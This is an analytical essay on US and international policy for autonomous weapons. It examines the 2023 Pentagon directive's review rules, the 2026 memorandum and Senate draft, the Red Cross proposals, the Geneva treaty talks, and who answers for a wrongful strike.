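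| Supervised, defending an uncrewed vehicle against equipment | No | A patrol boat's gun that fires at an attacking drone |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | No | A patrol boat that jams a drone's radio |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Twice | Patrol boats that hunt for enemy attack craft without supervision |

The directive limits the supervised exemptions to equipment, which it calls "materiel", but this protects people less than it seems to. A speedboat is presumably equipment, and firing on it would probably kill its crew.

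A weapon that has both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode counts as autonomous. This could include drones that run Anduril's Lattice, which has a setting for whether they ask for permission. But the exemption depends on how the military intends the weapon to function, which outsiders cannot check. Commanders in the field need new approval to use a weapon outside its exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

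It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) reported that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 directive, and that an official would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found officials just as reluctant to comment nine months after the directive was reissued. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the reviews were secret.

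The reissue ran to 24 pages, up from 15, and added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### "Always in the loop"

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human operator in the loop, and senior reviewers can approve weapons that attack without further human intervention. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the department reissued the directive that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in its policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in the summer of 2026 a Pentagon official still told a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

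The official may have meant that a person always makes the initial decision to use the weapon. That is true, but by that standard a mine also has a human in the loop, because a person laid it.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a stronger promise from Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war against Iran. He wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper was stating how he intended his forces to work, so a later commander could drop the promise without breaking the directive.

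American officials have written the phrase into policy when they wanted it there. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a White House rule that forbids using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The absence of a similar rule from Directive 3000.09 therefore looks deliberate. (The nuclear rule came from guidance issued alongside a 2024 memorandum. The White House rescinded both in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the rule still stands.)

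### An update due on 3 September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, rescinded them. It set a 90-day deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

No new version had appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it. Congress should know which, because the law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Until a new text appears, outsiders can examine only the 2023 version.

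The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain, but its provisions could support either looser or stricter rules. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer reviews. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A strict reading would rule out an armed submarine that its owners can reach only twice a day, but the words "as needed" allow a more lenient reading. The memorandum does not mention human judgement, the central idea of the existing directive.

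CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the broader change of treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The current directive covers the drone that carries out a strike but not the separate software that recommended the target, even though a mistaken recommendation can kill as many people as a mistake by the drone.

*Defining Autonomy* also describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. This slightly overstates the change, since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years.

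Critics object that a policy is too easy to change. The researcher Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without approval from Congress. The executive branch does not need that approval, but it cannot act entirely in secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and, until the end of 2029, send it a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress therefore learns much more than the public, but it cannot block a change without passing a law.

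Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. His trust is reasonable, because no commander wants a weapon that hits her own side, but reliability does not ensure human judgement. A weapon could work perfectly and still attack a vessel that no person had considered.

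### The Senate committee's list

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill, which would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee would add to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

| Draft requirement | What it would mean on the patrol |
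|---|---|
| Human operators can supervise the system | Somebody ashore can follow what each armed boat is doing |
| People can intervene or end an attack | The boats have a stop command that works |
| A fail-safe allows manual control | An operator can take the gun back when the software fails |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | She sees the camera picture as well as the label "hostile" |
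| The system records its data and logic for selecting targets | Investigators can find out why a boat fired |

The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might be its most useful part. A record of Patriot's near misses in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, would have given sceptics of its automatic mode evidence to cite.

The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It would also give much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

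The list's effect on human-instructed weapons would depend on its final wording. If operators must be *able* to supervise a weapon whenever it might fire, an armed submarine out of contact would be illegal, and a homing missile that nobody can recall might be too. If the weapon only needs equipment for supervision, both could be legal, and the requirement would have little effect on the missions where contact is worst.

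The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in the summer. Indirect evidence suggests that it had not become law by the end of November, so for now the list is best read as a proposal. The draft also calls for a new military command for robots, and in a memo of 30 November the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass the legislation such a command needs.

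That memo concerns the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin work by 1 October 2027. The memo deals with careers, purchasing and deadlines, but whoever trains the crews and writes their procedures will strongly influence what "appropriate" means in practice.

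### A doctrine that outsiders cannot read

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which guides staffs in choosing and striking targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) attributes this report to internal documents seen by Bloomberg. The new version is unpublished, so other accounts of it depend on Bloomberg's report of 25 June. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

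The passage that attracted attention foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," as quoted in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026). Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to watching them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) gives a milder version, in which humans initiate actions under the current rules and such systems are a future possibility. The milder version is probably closer to the text, because Sputnik, a Russian state agency, has no obvious motive to make American doctrine sound more restrained, and Wondrasek's own quotation contrasts these systems with "today's" arrangements.

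Even the quoted words are ambiguous, since an AI system that "initiates actions" might send a drone to take a closer look, add a target to a list, or open fire. If it could open fire, firing would change from human-controlled to human-supervised. The doctrine reportedly warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, but offers no ethical guidelines for the dilemmas it acknowledges. Any weapon built on this idea would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09, which already permits supervised weapons.

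### Britain, the Red Cross and Geneva

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In Wondrasek's strict version, a person must be able to understand, veto and answer for each use of force.

British policy uses both vocabularies. The Cove quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a broader policy paper that promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that paper, the involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance. This policy sounds stricter than the American position but is close to it in practice.

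The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed more specific rules in 2021. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the length and area of use, and the situations in which they may be used, for example by keeping them away from civilians. Operators would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time. A navy could check whether its boats meet these limits far more easily than whether human control over them is "meaningful".

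Governments have discussed a possible treaty since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, more than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block a proposal.

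The talks ran through the night and broke down shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The conference then adopted a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. The Guardian emphasises Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames both countries for diluting the agreement.

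States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined it, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the two earlier treaties.

### Does the law require a decision on each attack?

Arguments for strict human control often start from the existing law of war. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that both judgements depend on the circumstances. An enemy boat may be a lawful target when it is alone at sea, but may not be when it is tied up beside a ferry. They conclude that a person has to judge each attack.

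Defenders reply that the law places these duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack and does not require a separate decision for every shot. An artillery officer who orders a barrage, for example, makes one decision about many shells. The law also does not require a person to be watching when the weapon strikes.

The reply is sound, but it raises the question of what counts as one attack. If six boats may fire on any enemy craft they meet in ten days, a government could describe the whole patrol as a single attack, decided before departure. The duty to weigh civilian harm would then apply only once, before anyone knew what the encounters would involve. If every encounter is a new attack, somebody has to weigh that harm each time. The law sets no number of hours or miles beyond which one attack becomes several, which is partly why the Red Cross wants explicit limits on time and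 area.

Some objections do not depend on current law. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that people may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. This objection applies however good a system's sensors are, but it leaves open whether a commander who orders a missile strike has entrusted the decision to the missile.

### Can judgement come first?

The American standard assumes that a person can exercise judgement in advance. Its defenders can point out that armies have long relied on such judgement, for example when a crew fires a homing missile.

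Critics reply that allowing a delay of a minute does not justify allowing a delay of a week. One difference is that the boats meet many more vessels in a week. The six boats meet 120 vessels a day, or five an hour. Suppose they may fire on enemy attack craft, and the software mistakes one harmless vessel in 1,000 for a target.

| Length of the permission | Vessels met | Expected attacks on harmless vessels |
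|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.5 | 0.0025 |
| 6 hours | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1 day | 120 | 0.12 |
| 10 days | 1,200 | 1.2 |

The commander makes one decision in each row, with the same software and perhaps the same care. Yet the longest permission is likely to lead to at least one wrongful attack, while the shortest does so once in 400 uses. The table also understates the risk of the longer permissions, because it leaves out ceasefires and other changes that make orders go out of date.

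A person can therefore exercise real judgement in advance, but that judgement weakens as the permission gets longer and the area busier. Rejecting advance judgement altogether is hard to justify, since a half-hour permission in an empty sector may be safer than a tired officer approving shots. But the weakening is also an argument against any standard that, like the directive, sets no maximum length for the permission.

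### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose one of the boats sinks a trawler. Critics fear that nobody will be to blame, since the commander did not choose the trawler, the programmers did not know about it, and a court cannot punish software. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or serious carelessness, and each person involved may have had none of these.

The Pentagon says responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. Its directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The state is also responsible for what its forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. Defenders add that other weapons also cause accidents, and that not every accident is a crime.

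All this identifies someone to hold responsible, but it does not make the blame fair. An officer who had five seconds to check a label is easy to punish but may have been the least able to prevent the mistake. Investigators would do better to examine the decision to release the boats. They could ask whether the commander knew the software's error rate, how busy she expected the strait to be, and why she allowed ten days instead of one. They can do this only if somebody kept the order, the test results and the boat's records. The Senate draft would require keeping at least the boat's records.

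Someone must also assign blame fairly. People sat at the consoles throughout the Hornet shooting, but the investigators still disagreed about whether to discipline anyone.

### The standards applied to a gun

The table applies the American standard, the strict version of meaningful human control and the Red Cross proposals to one function, firing.

| Mode of firing | Appropriate human judgment | A person understands and can veto each use of force | Red Cross proposals |
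|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-controlled** | Allowed, normally without senior review | Met if the officer has the time and evidence to refuse | Outside the proposed limits, because a person decides on each attack |
| **Human-supervised** | Allowed, and exempt from senior review for many defensive uses | Met only if she has time to understand the target before the system fires | Allowed against suitable targets, away from civilians, if she can stop it in time |
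| **Human-instructed** | Allowed after two senior reviews, or a waiver | Not met | Ruled out where nobody can supervise the weapon or switch it off |

A person's approval does not automatically satisfy the strict standard. Wondrasek repeats reports that Israeli operators took about 20 seconds to approve each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. That is little time to understand a target. Wondrasek also summarises proposals by Eli Talbert, who would hide the software's confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, and would require a one-sentence reason for each decision. A navy could check whether its officers follow both practices.

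Supervised firing causes the sharpest disagreement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that time pressure and automation bias turn supervision into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. This fairly describes a seven-second veto. But if so, the strict standard would forbid a frigate's crew from using the only defence fast enough to save them. Its supporters could make an exception for weapons that shoot down missiles, as the Red Cross proposals in effect do, but they would have to drop the claim that every use of force needs a person who understands it.

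The American standard has the opposite weakness. If senior officials agreed, the navy could send six armed boats into a busy strait for ten days with permission to fire, and the directive would offer no clear ground for objecting. The directive's defenders may well be right that no sensible official would approve such a patrol, but the safeguard would then be the officials' good sense, exercised in reviews the public cannot see.

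These standards all concern the use of force. They would not help the fishing crew whose engine is on fire, because a patrol boat that fails to help them uses no force. Maritime law places the duty to rescue people at sea on the master of a ship, and the patrol boat has no master on board.
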